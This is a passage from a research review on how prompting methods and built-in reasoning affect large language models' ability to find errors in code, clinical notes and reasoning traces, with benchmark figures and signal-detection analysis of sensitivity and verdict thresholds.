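With CoT, GPT-4o flagged far more contracts but was no better at telling vulnerable ones from sound ones. GPT-5.2 became less likely to flag contracts, which raised its F1 although its sensitivity didn't improve. Only Claude 3 Sonnet clearly got better at separating vulnerable contracts from sound ones, while Claude 3 Opus, from the same family, got somewhat worse. The best F1 in the study was 78.8, from GPT-4.1 with the vanilla prompt. Flagging every contract would score 66.7.

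Five of the 48 published results, all for OpenAI's o1, o3-mini and o4-mini, are impossible on a balanced test. For example, o4-mini with tree-of-thought has a recall of 95.3% and a precision of 43.9%, but at that recall its precision would be 48.8% even if it had flagged every sound contract. The scoring may have left out some replies, such as unreadable ones, in which case the other models' false-alarm rates could be wrong too. The vulnerable contracts also come from one collection and the sound ones from four others, including widely reused code such as Uniswap and OpenZeppelin, so a model could score above chance by recognising where a contract came from.

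### Telling a flawed function from its repaired version

Pairing each vulnerable function with its repaired version removes that shortcut, since the two are nearly identical. In *To Err is Machine*, Steenhoek, Rahman and colleagues (2024) tested 14 models on 386 such pairs from real C and C++ projects. They tried a vanilla prompt, ordinary few-shot examples, examples that paired a flawed function with its repair, and two kinds of few-shot CoT prompt. The reasoning in the CoT prompts came from published vulnerability reports or from the output of a program that analyses code.

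The best prompt for each model scored between 50.9% and 54.5% balanced accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. On average, the models gave the same verdict to both versions in 70% of pairs, whereas tossing a coin for each function would give 50%. So the verdicts weren't random, and they seem to have followed features that the two versions share rather than the few lines that differ.

Steenhoek and colleagues read 300 of the models' explanations to find reasoning errors. Of the 159 that discussed a safety check, such as a test that a value is within bounds, 80 misread it. Of the 96 that discussed an arithmetic operation, only 8 misread it. Writing out the steps doesn't help much if the model overlooks the line that makes the code safe.

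These models date from early 2024. *From Lab to Reality* (Lu and Lagaisse, 2025) used the same paired design to test four newer open models on 200 vulnerabilities in Linux and Chromium that became public from May 2025 on. The models judged 13,326 functions one at a time. Only 263 were vulnerable, so flagging every function would give an F1 of 3.9%. The best combination of model and prompt reached an F1 of 5.4%, with unreadable replies counted as wrong. No model judged both versions correctly in more than 6% of pairs.

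Adding examples to the prompt raised all of Mistral-Small's scores and lowered all of the other three models' scores. Mistral-Small still got only 15 pairs right, up from 11. The study's CoT prompt is a weak test of reasoning because it listed five things to consider but told the model to return only a verdict in JSON. Lu and Lagaisse also turned off built-in reasoning in the one model that had it and capped replies at 384 tokens.

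The effect of this CoT prompt on Qwen2.5-Coder's F1 depended on how the researchers treated unreadable replies. When they counted them as wrong, F1 fell from 3.7% with the vanilla prompt to 3.0% with CoT. When they left them out, F1 rose from 5.5% to 8.2%. The share of pairs the model judged correctly fell either way, so the rise in F1 is not evidence that CoT made it better at spotting the repair.

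Models do much better on pairs when they know what to look for. *One Bug, Hundreds Behind* (2025) starts from a bug that developers have already fixed and has models search for the same pattern elsewhere. In one set-up, Llama 4 judged both versions correctly in 79.1% of pairs. When the researchers gave models a written rule describing the bug but removed the instruction to reason line by line, three smaller models scored about 25%, the rate expected from guessing, or lower. Larger models' scores changed little. Without the instruction, the Llama 3 models often answered "No", so CoT made them flag bugs more often, as it did for most models on smart contracts.

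### Examples that show only bugs

As predicted in the previous section, a one-sided set of examples shifted the judge's threshold in *Improving MPI Error Detection and Repair with Large Language Models* (2026). MPI is a standard that lets many processors work on one program by passing messages. The researchers had ChatGPT judge 241 MPI programs, about 174 of them defective, in five trials per prompt. The few-shot prompt contained nine examples, all defective, each with its bug explained. Another prompt added a list of checks to the examples, such as whether message sizes match, and required about 100 words of review for each.

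| Prompt | Recall | False-alarm rate | Accuracy | F1 | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 35% | 31% | 44.4% | 47.5 | 0.1 |
| Nine defective examples | 71% | 80% | 56.3% | 69.8 | −0.3 |
| Examples and step-by-step checks | 98% | 74% | 77.8% | 86.4 | 1.4 |
| Flag every program | 100% | 100% | 72.2% | 83.9 | 0 |

Adding examples raised ChatGPT's accuracy by 12 points, which the paper attributes to the demonstrations of real bugs. But the examples also raised the share of programs it flagged from 34% to 73%, which increases accuracy when 72% of programs are defective. With the examples, it flagged a larger share of the sound programs than of the defective ones. Adding the checks did help it tell the two apart, although its F1 was only 2.5 points above that of flagging every program. The study didn't test a prompt with the checks alone, so it can't show whether the examples contributed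 anything.

Choosing examples from the model's past mistakes carries a similar risk. Hannan, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *On the Difficulty of Selecting Few-Shot Examples for Effective LLM-based Vulnerability Detection*, gave models examples that the models had consistently judged wrongly, which made them more likely to call a program vulnerable. This is probably because a model that misses many flaws makes most of its mistakes on vulnerable programs, so most of its examples are vulnerable programs. Choosing examples similar to the program under review worked better, as did combining the two methods. The gains were measurable for Python and JavaScript but small for C and C++.

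Examples help more clearly when one type of flaw can take many forms. In *Exploring Automated Vulnerability Identification in JavaScript Code Using Large Language Models*, Kaushik, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a snippet had one particular type of flaw. For cross-site scripting, a flaw in how a web page handles untrusted text, GPT-4o mini's accuracy rose from 46% to 76–78% when the prompt included one positive and one negative example similar to the snippet. In the study's main task, models chose among five flaw types for snippets that were all vulnerable. CoT raised GPT-4o mini from 34% to 35%, about one snippet out of 125, and lowered Gemini 1.5 Flash from 29% to 18%.

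When models had to find the faulty lines, extra information mattered more than prompt format. In *Large Language Models for Fault Localization*, Xiao, Gong and colleagues (2025) gave four models Java programs and counted a success only if the model named exactly the faulty lines. Their main measure was the chance of at least one success in ten tries. On 163 bugs planted in short programs, adding two examples to the prompt raised GPT-4.1 mini's score from 51.4% to 56.6%, and adding three raised DeepSeek-V3's from 54.7% to 58.6%. Examples didn't consistently help Gemini 2.5 Flash, and CoT had mixed effects across the models.

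On 395 real bugs from open-source projects, adding the users' bug report to a prompt without examples raised Gemini's score from 5.8% to 23.9% and GPT-4.1 mini's from 4.4% to 15.5%. A bug report describes what the program did wrong, and a model can't get that information from a request for reasoning or an example from another program.

### Mistakes in clinical notes

*MEDEC* (2024) is the standard test for mistakes in clinical notes. It contains 3,848 texts, each with either no error or one error inserted by annotators with clinical training. For example, one altered note diagnoses aortic stenosis where the findings point to hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a different heart disease. Most of the texts come from medical exam questions, and 488 come from real hospital notes. The test set has 925 texts, of which 475 contain an error, so a model that reported an error in every text would detect errors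 with 51.4% accuracy. A model that never reported an error would score 48.6% on both detecting errors and locating the faulty sentence, because an error-free text left unflagged counts as correct on both tasks.

Seventeen teams competed on this data in MEDIQA-CORR 2024, a shared task to detect, locate and correct the errors. According to *A Scoping Review of Natural Language Processing in Addressing Medically Inaccurate Information* (2025), the winning system used retrieved material and automatically optimised few-shot prompts, but the organisers ranked teams mainly on the quality of their corrections. Wu, Hasan and colleagues (2024), in *KnowLab_AIMed at MEDIQA-CORR 2024*, combined examples with CoT and came third in detecting and locating errors and seventh in correcting them. Another team, PromptMind, used CoT with several models and scored 62.2% on detection and 60.9% on location. These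 results can't show which prompt works best, because the teams also differed in their models and other methods.

In *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting*, Ahmed, Jerome and colleagues (2025) compared prompts on one model, GPT-4.1. They started with a vanilla prompt, then added one or ten examples from the training set, chosen either at random or by similarity to the note under review. The recall and d' below are calculated from the published accuracy and false-alarm rate.

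| Prompt for GPT-4.1 | Detection accuracy | Location accuracy | Recall | False-alarm rate | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 68.1% | 65.7% | 64% | 27.7% | 0.95 |
| One random example | 70.2% | 66.7% | 67% | 26.9% | 1.07 |
| Ten random examples | 71.2% | 67.0% | 67% | 24.4% | 1.14 |
| One retrieved example | 71.7% | 68.1% | 69% | 25.2% | 1.16 |
| Ten retrieved examples | 72.9% | 70.4% | 67% | 21.1% | 1.25 |

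Here examples made the model better at telling flawed notes from sound ones, with little change in its threshold for flagging a note. The abstract says that random examples increased false alarms, but the paper's figures show a decrease. The model caught no more errors with ten retrieved examples than with ten random ones. Retrieved examples gave better detection only because they led to about 15 fewer false alarms among the 450 sound notes.

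Ahmed and colleagues also compared ten random examples with ten retrieved ones on eight other models. Retrieval improved detection and location for all of them, but the gain in detection ranged from 0.3 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 3.4 points for GPT-4o. They did not test a chain-of-thought prompt.

Models with similar accuracy can make very different errors. With ten random examples, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 both scored about 71% on detection. The published recall for each type of error implies that GPT-5 caught 96% of the flawed notes and GPT-4.1 caught 67%. Given their accuracy, GPT-5 must then have wrongly flagged about 55% of the sound notes, against 24% for GPT-4.1. GPT-5 separated flawed notes from sound ones better (d' of 1.6 against 1.1) but used a much lower threshold for flagging them. Retrieved examples cut GPT-5's false-alarm rate to about 48% and barely changed its recall.

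Two doctors, who each reviewed some of the test notes, scored 79.6% and 71.6% on detection, while GPT-5 scored 74.1% when given retrieved examples. GPT-4.1 located errors more accurately than either doctor (70.4% against 65.9% and 66.8%), though the comparison is rough because the doctors saw fewer notes. On the notes that both doctors reviewed, they agreed on whether there was an error only 69% of the time, so even an expert may be unsure what the test counts as a mistake. All of these results are for English notes. *MedErrBench* (2026), a newer multilingual benchmark, is meant to address this limit.

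### Calculation, facts and conventions

Finding an error may require a calculation, a fact about the field, or the convention for what counts as an error. In principle, a CoT prompt lets the model work through the calculation, and examples show it the convention. Reasoning can't supply a fact that the model lacks, but a retrieved example might. The results above only partly fit this account.

CoT has helped less on code than one might expect, given that finding a flaw often means tracing values through a program and that CoT's largest gains elsewhere came on mathematics. Most of the gains in recall on smart contracts came with more false alarms, and no form of CoT lifted the 2024 models much above guessing on paired functions. Tracing values helps only if the model has read each line correctly, and these models misread half of the safety checks they discussed. In the MPI study, adding the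 list of checks did improve the model's skill, but the list also told the model which kinds of mistake to look for, so the result is as much evidence for stating the convention as for reasoning.

In clinical notes, random examples produced about two-thirds of the total gain in detection accuracy, even though they seldom concern the patient's condition and finding errors in notes should depend mostly on medical facts. They probably helped by showing what inserted errors look like and how much imprecision a sound note can contain. Retrieved examples probably did not work mainly by adding medical facts, since that should also have helped GPT-4.1 catch more errors, and they only reduced its false alarms.

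Retrieval doesn't always help. In the MPI study, adding retrieved programs to the prompt that already had examples and checks cut accuracy from 77.8% to between 57% and 63%. The paper's explanation is that the retrieved code often wasn't annotated with its errors, and that programs that look alike can differ in the one detail that matters. The retrieved clinical notes, by contrast, had the faulty sentence marked and corrected.

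Whether a verdict counts as right can also depend on conventions. About 12% of the flaw labels in the smart-contract set are for using an outdated compiler (the program that translates the source code) or for not requiring one exact compiler version. In one case, Claude 3 Opus called a contract sound partly because it specified a stable, tested compiler version, but the label listed that version as the flaw. A written definition or a labelled example of that flaw might resolve such a disagreement, but more reasoning alone wouldn't, because the model had already considered the compiler version and applied a different standard.

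## Do prompts still matter for models that reason by default?

Because a reasoning model reasons without being asked, the evaluator mostly decides how much reasoning to allow rather than how to ask for it.

The reasoning also differs from a reply to a CoT prompt. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CodeJudgeBench*, describe it as a long chain of thought in which the model can backtrack, check its own work and reflect. The reasoning traces collected for *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (the DeltaBench paper) average 4,418 tokens, and the longest has 13,246. Annotators judged 27% of the sections redundant and about 68% of the reflections, where a model goes back over its own work, useless. These shares are probably higher than usual, because the researchers favoured traces that were likely to contain errors.

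Evaluators can control built-in reasoning with an on-off switch in some models and effort levels in others, and some developers release a separate reasoning version. The switch can itself be a prompt. In InternVL3.5, an open model that takes images and text, the system prompt (the instructions that come before the user's own) turns reasoning on or off.

### Thinking compared with a better prompt

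*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a better prompt can replace built-in reasoning. It used three small Qwen 3 models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, whose built-in reasoning ("thinking") can be turned on or off. The models had to pick the better of two replies, using pairs from RewardBench, a standard test for automated judges. Each model saw every pair in both orders. With thinking off, the researchers also tried adding solved examples, a rubric, or a reference answer written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the prompt. The table gives accuracy for the 4-billion-parameter model, and its last column gives the amount of computation relative to the plain prompt.

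| Setting | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Mean | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 95.1% | 60.1% | 84.2% | 77.1% | 79.1% | 1.00 |
| Repeated runs combined | 96.1% | 61.7% | 84.5% | 77.8% | 80.0% | 3.00 |
| Seven examples | 94.3% | 69.4% | 91.7% | 79.2% | 83.6% | 8.16 |
| Rubric | 93.2% | 68.9% | 95.3% | 78.5% | 84.0% | 1.28 |
| Reference answer | 95.1% | 70.3% | 90.0% | 85.7% | 85.3% | 1.42 |
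| Thinking | 96.1% | 78.8% | 87.7% | 96.1% | 89.7% | 1.82 |

Thinking added 10.5 points for 1.82 times the compute, while seven examples added 4.5 points for 8.16 times. The smaller models also gained about 10 points from thinking and about 4 from seven examples. The examples use so much compute because each contains a whole question with two replies, so the judge reads seven extra cases for every one it decides. The gap would probably be smaller in money or time, because providers usually charge more for text a model writes than for text it reads, and they can often process a fixed block of examples once and reuse the result.

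Thinking helped most on the reasoning group, which contains mathematics and code, and hardly at all on ordinary chat. Sprague and colleagues found a similar pattern for CoT prompts. The reasoning group is also the closest to error-finding, since each of its pairs contains a correct reply and a flawed one.

Accuracy on pairs can be converted into sensitivity (d'). Suppose the judge picks the reply with less evidence of a mistake. The difference in evidence between a flawed reply and a sound one averages d' and has a spread of √2, because it combines the spread of both. The judge is therefore right with a probability whose z value is d'/√2, which gives

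d' = √2 × z(accuracy)

On the reasoning group, sensitivity (d') was 1.05 without thinking and 2.49 with it. If this sensitivity carried over to single solutions, a judge set to catch 90% of flawed ones would wrongly flag about 59% of sound ones without thinking and 11% with it. The paired test can't measure the judge's verdict threshold, though, because one reply in each pair is always the right choice.

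Safety was the exception. A rubric beat thinking by 7.6 points for the largest model and 12.8 for the middle one. Jayarao and colleagues attribute this to the task, which requires a judge to apply a policy. The rubric spelled out what counted as a correct refusal, and a model can't work out an unstated policy by thinking longer. They report that rubrics won on safety at every size, but the smallest model scored 44.0% with the rubric and 47.8% without it.

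Jayarao and colleagues added rubrics, examples and reference answers only for judges with thinking turned off. They found that these additions don't fully replace built-in reasoning in small models, but they didn't test whether the same additions help a model that already reasons.

Thinking also made the 4-billion-parameter model's verdicts more consistent. It raised consistency from 83.4% to 91.3% in tests where the researchers swapped the order of the replies, and from 73.9% to 83.5% in tests where they padded the worse reply with extra words.

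### When the other models reason on request

Jayarao and colleagues compared thinking with a prompt that only presented the question and the two replies. Jiang and colleagues used a stronger baseline in CodeJudgeBench, which has 5,352 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer to a coding task, such as writing a program, repairing one or writing a test for one. They told general-purpose models to solve the task themselves before comparing the answers, so even those without built-in reasoning were prompted to reason.

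Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash still did badly, averaging 59.1% and 54.8%, where guessing would give 50%. Qwen3-8B, a small thinking model, averaged 65.6% and beat two models trained specifically as judges, Prometheus-14B (57.0%) and Self-Taught-70B (56.4%). Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 82.1%.

Most of these comparisons mix thinking with other differences between models, such as age and training on code. Two models built on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 are a closer match. The version tuned for code scored 57.2%, and the version trained on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 scored 67.7%. So training on reasoning traces seems to add something that asking a model to reason doesn't, at least for models of that generation.

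Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Crit*, found smaller gains. Their judges looked at a question about an image and two replies, and decided which reply was better on one criterion, such as logic or factual accuracy. The prompt asked every judge to justify its choice first. Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match those of human annotators:

| Model | Open-ended tasks, thinking off | Thinking on | Reasoning tasks, thinking off | Thinking on |
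|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 59.1% | 61.0% | 62.0% | 65.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 54.2% | 60.6% | 56.9% | 70.7% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 65.4% | 65.1% | 71.4% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.5% | 64.9% | 71.4% | 73.9% |

Thinking clearly helped the 8-billion-parameter models and did little for the larger ones. The InternVL comparison is cleaner because it used the same model with thinking on and off, while the Qwen comparison used two separately trained versions. Xiong and colleagues suggest that larger models have already learned to follow criteria. Asking for a justification may also have given the larger models most of the benefit of thinking.

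For the reasoning tasks, Xiong and colleagues kept only pairs in which both replies were right or both were wrong. Their judges compared the quality of the reasoning and never had to identify which answer was wrong, so the small gains for large models may not apply to error-finding.

### Finding every error in a long trace

DeltaBench is closer to error-finding, and its results suggest the opposite. It has 1,236 traces written by three early reasoning models. The traces average 16 sections each, and experts marked the sections that contain errors. The critic model must list all of these sections. The researchers compute precision and recall on faulty sections, then average F1 over traces.

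| Critic | Built-in reasoning | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | No | 57.19 | 37.35 | 40.76 |
| GPT-4o mini | No | 49.88 | 35.37 | 37.82 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 32.33 | 28.13 | 27.33 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 29.20 | 32.66 | 28.43 |
| o1-preview | Yes | 27.92 | 30.59 | 26.97 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | No | 30.12 | 28.63 | 26.73 |
| o1-mini | Yes | 22.90 | 22.90 | 19.89 |
| Qwen2.5-32B trained on R1 traces | Yes | 17.19 | 18.65 | 16.28 |

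The reasoning models had no advantage here. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 scored about the same, and OpenAI's two reasoning models trailed GPT-4o mini by 11 and 18 points. The Qwen model trained on R1's traces scored about 10 points below the ordinary Qwen2.5-32B, although it had scored about 10 points above the code-tuned Qwen model at choosing between programs.

GPT-4 Turbo's lead over DeepSeek-R1 comes mainly from recall, which was 28 points higher, while precision was only 5 points higher. GPT-4 Turbo may have flagged more sections. A critic that reports only the error it considers decisive would also score low on recall, even if its verdict on the whole trace was right. We can't tell from the benchmark's scores whether the gap comes from these differences in reporting or from a real difference in skill.

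DeltaBench also found that critics did worse as traces grew from 1,000–3,000 tokens to 4,000–7,000. Most critics were best at recognising calculation errors and worst at recognising strategy errors. DeepSeek-V3, for example, had an F1 of 36% on calculation errors and 23% on strategy errors. All three reasoning models that wrote the traces were worse at criticising their own traces than other models', and DeepSeek-R1's score was 36% lower on its own.

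The DeltaBench finding about reasoning models may be out of date, since the critic models it covers are from 2024 and early 2025. In the later test by von Recum and colleagues, Qwen3-30B located the first mistake much more often with built-in reasoning than without it on three of five tasks. But that test used much shorter solutions and required one location instead of a full list, so it doesn't directly overturn the DeltaBench result.

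Whether the judge sees one program or two also matters. In part of CodeJudgeBench, ten thinking models scored each program separately from 1 to 5. They gave the correct and the incorrect program the same score in 37% to 60% of pairs. QwQ-32B, an early Qwen reasoning model, scored the correct program higher in 46.1% of pairs, lower in 7.3%, and the same in 46.6%. With ties broken at random, it would be right 69% of the time, compared with 77% when it saw both programs together. The Qwen model trained on R1 traces fell from 67% when it saw both programs to 45% when it scored them separately, because it often scored the faulty program higher. In error-finding the judge usually sees one piece of work, so accuracy on pairs probably overstates its ability.

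### Adding prompts to a model that already reasons

If a model already reasons, asking it to think step by step may be redundant. Results for GPT-5.2 on smart contracts and for current models in *AbductionBench* suggest that this instruction now has a small and uneven effect.

Worked examples can do more harm, as the GSM8K experiments on models specialised for reasoning showed. Albright, Muktadir and colleagues (2026), in *Absurd World*, found the same on a task that is trivial for people. A model reads the commentary on a football penalty shoot-out and names the winner, sometimes under altered rules, such as a point for every miss. The plain prompt already asked for reasoning, and the few-shot prompt added three solved cases.

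Without examples, DeepSeek-R1 answered all 700 questions correctly, 100 for each of seven sets of rules. With examples, it made 55 mistakes, and its accuracy ranged from 0.88 when misses earned points to 0.98 under ordinary football rules. Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Ultra, the other reasoning model in the study, also had a perfect score without examples and scored between 0.94 and 1.00 with them.

Albright and colleagues drew the few-shot questions from the half that models had found harder, which would lower scores even if the examples had no effect. That is a less likely explanation for DeepSeek-R1, which had made no mistakes without examples. Albright and colleagues suspect that models were unfamiliar with this style of prompt, but the examples might also have changed the format of the replies so that the scoring program couldn't read some of them.

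Examples did help in one case, when the team with the lowest score won. GPT-4.1 mini, which has no built-in reasoning, scored 0.78 without examples and 0.98 with them. It had been getting this kind of rule wrong, while DeepSeek-R1 had no such weakness for examples to correct. In error-finding, examples that show an unfamiliar standard might still help a reasoning model, but examples of how to check a sum would help it less.

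The number of criteria in a prompt can also change a reasoning model's verdicts. Xiong and colleagues asked about one criterion per prompt in their main test, then put all the criteria for a pair into a single prompt and asked for a verdict on each. On reasoning tasks, o4-mini fell from 80.9% to 75.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 73.1% to 71.0%, while GPT-5 rose from 77.4% to 79.6%. GPT-4o, which has no built-in reasoning, fell from 69.8% to 63.2%.

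The changes of about 2 points are only about nine of the 425 verdicts and could be chance, but o4-mini's loss is less likely to be. Xiong and colleagues attribute such losses to the model writing its verdicts one after another, which lets an early verdict influence later ones. On pairs where people preferred one reply on some criteria and the other reply on others, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised a conflict 76% of the time with separate prompts and 57% with the joint one. Asking a model to check for five kinds of error in one reply carries the same risk.

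None of the judging studies in this section tested a flagship model from late 2026. The newest judges they used were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the direct comparisons of thinking on and off covered only models of up to 38 billion parameters, far smaller than a flagship. Some current flagships don't let users switch reasoning off, so only their developers can run that comparison on them.

### Reasoning that comes with the answer

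A judge's own reasoning is different from the reasoning it reads in the output it is judging. Reasoning models often produce a visible trace along with their answer, and an evaluator must decide whether to show that trace to the judge. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) tests how seeing the trace affects the judge.

The judges saw a question and a model's answer, either alone or with the reasoning behind it, and replied "certain" if they were sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" if not. They had to reply without reasoning first. The tests used 500 questions from each of four datasets, two factual and two mathematical.

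Qwen3-8B judged Qwen3-32B's answers to factual questions, of which only 35.6% were correct. It passed 63.8% when it saw only the answers and 93.6% when it also saw the reasoning, and its agreement with the truth fell from 54.6% to 41.2%. The table compares this result with two for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the same dataset. Recall, the false-alarm rate, d' and the criterion c (the verdict threshold) can all be calculated from the published error shares if "uncertain" counts as a flag.

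| Judge and source of the answers | Judge sees | Agreement | Recall | False-alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B on Qwen3-32B | Answer | 54.6% | 43% | 24% | 0.5 | +0.4 |
| | Answer and reasoning | 41.2% | 9% | 1% | 1.0 | +1.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Qwen3-8B | Answer | 75.8% | 71% | 9% | 1.9 | +0.4 |
| | Answer and reasoning | 84.0% | 92% | 44% | 1.6 | −0.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 on DeepSeek-V3.1 | Answer | 90.0% | 88% | 8% | 2.6 | +0.1 |
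| | Answer and reasoning | 55.8% | 37% | 22% | 0.4 | +0.5 |

Qwen3-8B became far more lenient, and its sensitivity did not fall. The second d' is imprecise because it rests on two false alarms among 178 correct answers, but the threshold clearly shifted.

Tu and colleagues interpret the middle result as a strong judge using the reasoning as evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did agree with the truth more often, but it was no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. It became stricter, which raised its agreement because 77% of the answers were wrong. The judges' apparent improvement on grade-school mathematics has a similar cause. When Qwen3-8B judged its own answers, seeing the reasoning behind them raised its agreement from 75.2% to 94.6%, but it then passed 99% of the answers, and 94% were correct.

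The most worrying result is that Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged DeepSeek-V3.1's answers very well when it saw only the answers, but little better than chance when it also saw the reasoning. With the same change, GPT-4o's agreement on those answers fell from 88.0% to 51.6%. Tu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's reasoning looks plausible and well structured even when its answer is wrong.

To find out what the judges were responding to, they inserted four true but irrelevant statements into the reasoning, such as the length of the Earth's orbit. With the statements at the start, the pass rate on a set of Qwen3-8B's answers fell from 91.0% to 61.0% when Qwen3-8B was the judge, and from 48.6% to 18.4% when GPT-4o was. Qwen3-8B's new rate was close to the 63.0% it gave the answers without any reasoning. Putting the statements at the end had much less effect on both judges. The statements didn't change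 the answers, so the judges were reacting partly to how smoothly the reasoning read.

A judge that does its own reasoning might resist this, but Tu and colleagues did not test one, citing the cost. CodeJudgeBench offers a partial check because most of its judges reason. On average, they were right 69.3% of the time when they saw only code stripped of comments, and 71.4% when they saw each model's full reply, including any explanation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best judge, did slightly worse with the full replies, at 80.6% against 81.4%. The extra text did little harm there, perhaps because the judge was comparing two replies that could both include a persuasive explanation, whereas a judge of a single answer sees only one.

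## Why does the same prompt help one model family more than another?

In Lin and colleagues' comparison of judges, asking for reasoning lowered the scores of all three LLaMA-2 chat models and raised Mixtral's. Models could respond differently because they differ in their training, in how readily they flag work as flawed, in how faithfully they follow an answer format, or in how often they reason when a prompt asks only for an answer. The evidence is strongest for the last explanation, because Ariel and colleagues measured spontaneous reasoning in 36 models.

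### Training, thresholds and answer formats

*Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (2026) compared prompts for writing code. Examples raised the scores of GPT-3.5 and Mistral-7B by more than ten points on average. Examples and CoT either helped GPT-4o only a little or lowered its scores, while Qwen2.5 still gained a lot from examples. The paper's explanation is that GPT-4o's more extensive training already supplies much of what a prompt used to add. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* points out that developers now train models on step-by-step solutions, so the models write in steps without being prompted to.

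Training probably causes most differences between families, but this is hard to test because these studies compare finished models. The other three explanations are more specific, and an evaluator can check them from a model's replies.

Model families can differ in their verdict threshold, which is how readily they accept an answer as accurate. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), models classified answers as accurate or not. GLM-5.3 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were almost equally accurate (96.7% and 96.5%), but 87% of GLM-5.3's mistakes were lenient, compared with 54% of Claude's. The prompt also changed the balance between lenient and strict mistakes. Across all the judges, the base prompt led to about 330 lenient mistakes and 76 strict ones, while the longest prompt led to 249 and 226.

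A prompt that makes judges stricter can therefore help one model and hurt another. Suppose two judges have the same sensitivity (d' = 1.10) and half the items are flawed. The first judge is lenient, with a criterion c of +1, and scores 63%. The second has a c of 0 and scores 71%. A prompt that lowers c by 1 for both swaps their scores, so it seems to help the first by 8 points and hurt the second by 8.

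A prompt can raise a model's score by changing the format of its answers without improving its judgement. Ariel and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-122B, an open model, to put only its final answer to GSM8K problems in a box. In 81% of its replies, the model wrote a bare answer with no box. Strict scoring, which reads only boxes, gave an accuracy of 11.4%, while content scoring, which also accepts correct answers in the wrong format, gave 40.2%. With CoT, the two scores were nearly equal, so the gain from CoT was 85.4 points with strict scoring and 56.8 with content scoring.

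Lenient scoring can also distort a comparison if it applies only to some replies. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026), a test of knowledge about Taiwan, used to score the boxed answer when a model wrote one and otherwise search the text for an option letter. A model that boxed its answer on 6% of exam items ranked two places above one that did so on 95%, because the search gave the first model credit that the second couldn't get. The benchmark now publishes a strict and a lenient score for every model.

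### Reasoning that nobody asked for

The fourth explanation is that a CoT prompt adds little to a model that already reasons without one. In *ReasonLab* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, five very different prompting techniques each raised accuracy by 3.9 to 4.7 points, and all five led the model to reason. Two techniques that didn't ask for reasoning didn't raise accuracy, and the gains disappeared in models with built-in reasoning.

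A model can still reason in its ordinary reply when its built-in reasoning is switched off. Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, tested six models, including GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and three sizes of Qwen3, with built-in reasoning off or at its lowest setting. A separate model judged whether the text before each answer contained a real reasoning step, such as a calculation or a deduction. The table shows how often it did.

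| Type of question | Built-in reasoning off | Also told to answer without any reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 5% | 0.1% |
| Multiple choice | 46% | 5% |
| Open-ended | 99.7% | 62% |

Models also differed in how often they gave only the answer under the same prompt. On the humanities questions in MMLU, Qwen3-32B did so 95.5% of the time, the smaller Qwen3-4B 36.8%, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 1.7%. An evaluator who compared CoT with these "direct" answers would be using a baseline that mostly lacks reasoning for Qwen3-32B but mostly includes it for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

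### Two ways to get a direct answer

Ariel and colleagues tested how much this matters. Of the 20 published comparisons they reviewed that had a direct-answer baseline, 16 did nothing to stop the model from reasoning there. Their own main experiment used 29 open-weight models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Phi and Qwen families, none larger than 35 billion parameters. They also tested six larger models and Qwen4-Max, a commercial flagship, with its reasoning mode off.

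Each model answered every question in three ways. The CoT prompt added "Let's think step by step." The requested baseline asked for only the final answer. The forced baseline made the same request, but the researchers also wrote the opening of the answer box into the model's reply and limited the model to 16 tokens, which is enough for a number or a few words but leaves almost no room to reason.

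The questions came from GSM8K, MATH-500 (competition mathematics) and BIG-Bench Hard (logic and language tasks). The researchers held back a fourth set, HotpotQA, to test their findings at the end. Because small changes in wording affect scores, they ran every condition with 24 randomly drawn prompt templates and averaged each model's gain over them.

The share of a model's requested answers that are longer than 16 tokens is called w. On average, w was 43% on both mathematics sets and 32% on BIG-Bench Hard. On GSM8K it ranged from 0% for some models to 100% for others. An evaluator can calculate w from the lengths of the replies alone, without knowing the right answers.

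Length is only a rough sign of reasoning. A language model checked 2,525 of the requested answers for a step of reasoning. It found one in at most 1% of the short answers, and in 63% of the long answers on GSM8K, 68% on MATH-500 and 44% on BIG-Bench Hard. Most of the other long answers only added text, such as a restatement of the question. So w is an upper limit on how often a model reasons.

The wording of the request also affects answer length. Every GSM8K answer was long when the prompt didn't mention working, and a third were still long when it instructed models not to show any working under any circumstances. Forced accuracy barely changed with the wording, ranging from 22.8% to 25.1%.

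### How the baseline changes the ranking

Two of the larger models show how a comparison between families can turn around. These are their results on GSM8K, with content scoring.

| Measure | Llama-3.1-70B | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Long requested answers (w) | 41% | 0.3% |
| Forced accuracy | 34.5% | 56.2% |
| Requested accuracy | 56.4% | 56.5% |
| CoT accuracy | 95.1% | 96.8% |
| CoT gain over forced answers | 60.6 | 40.6 |
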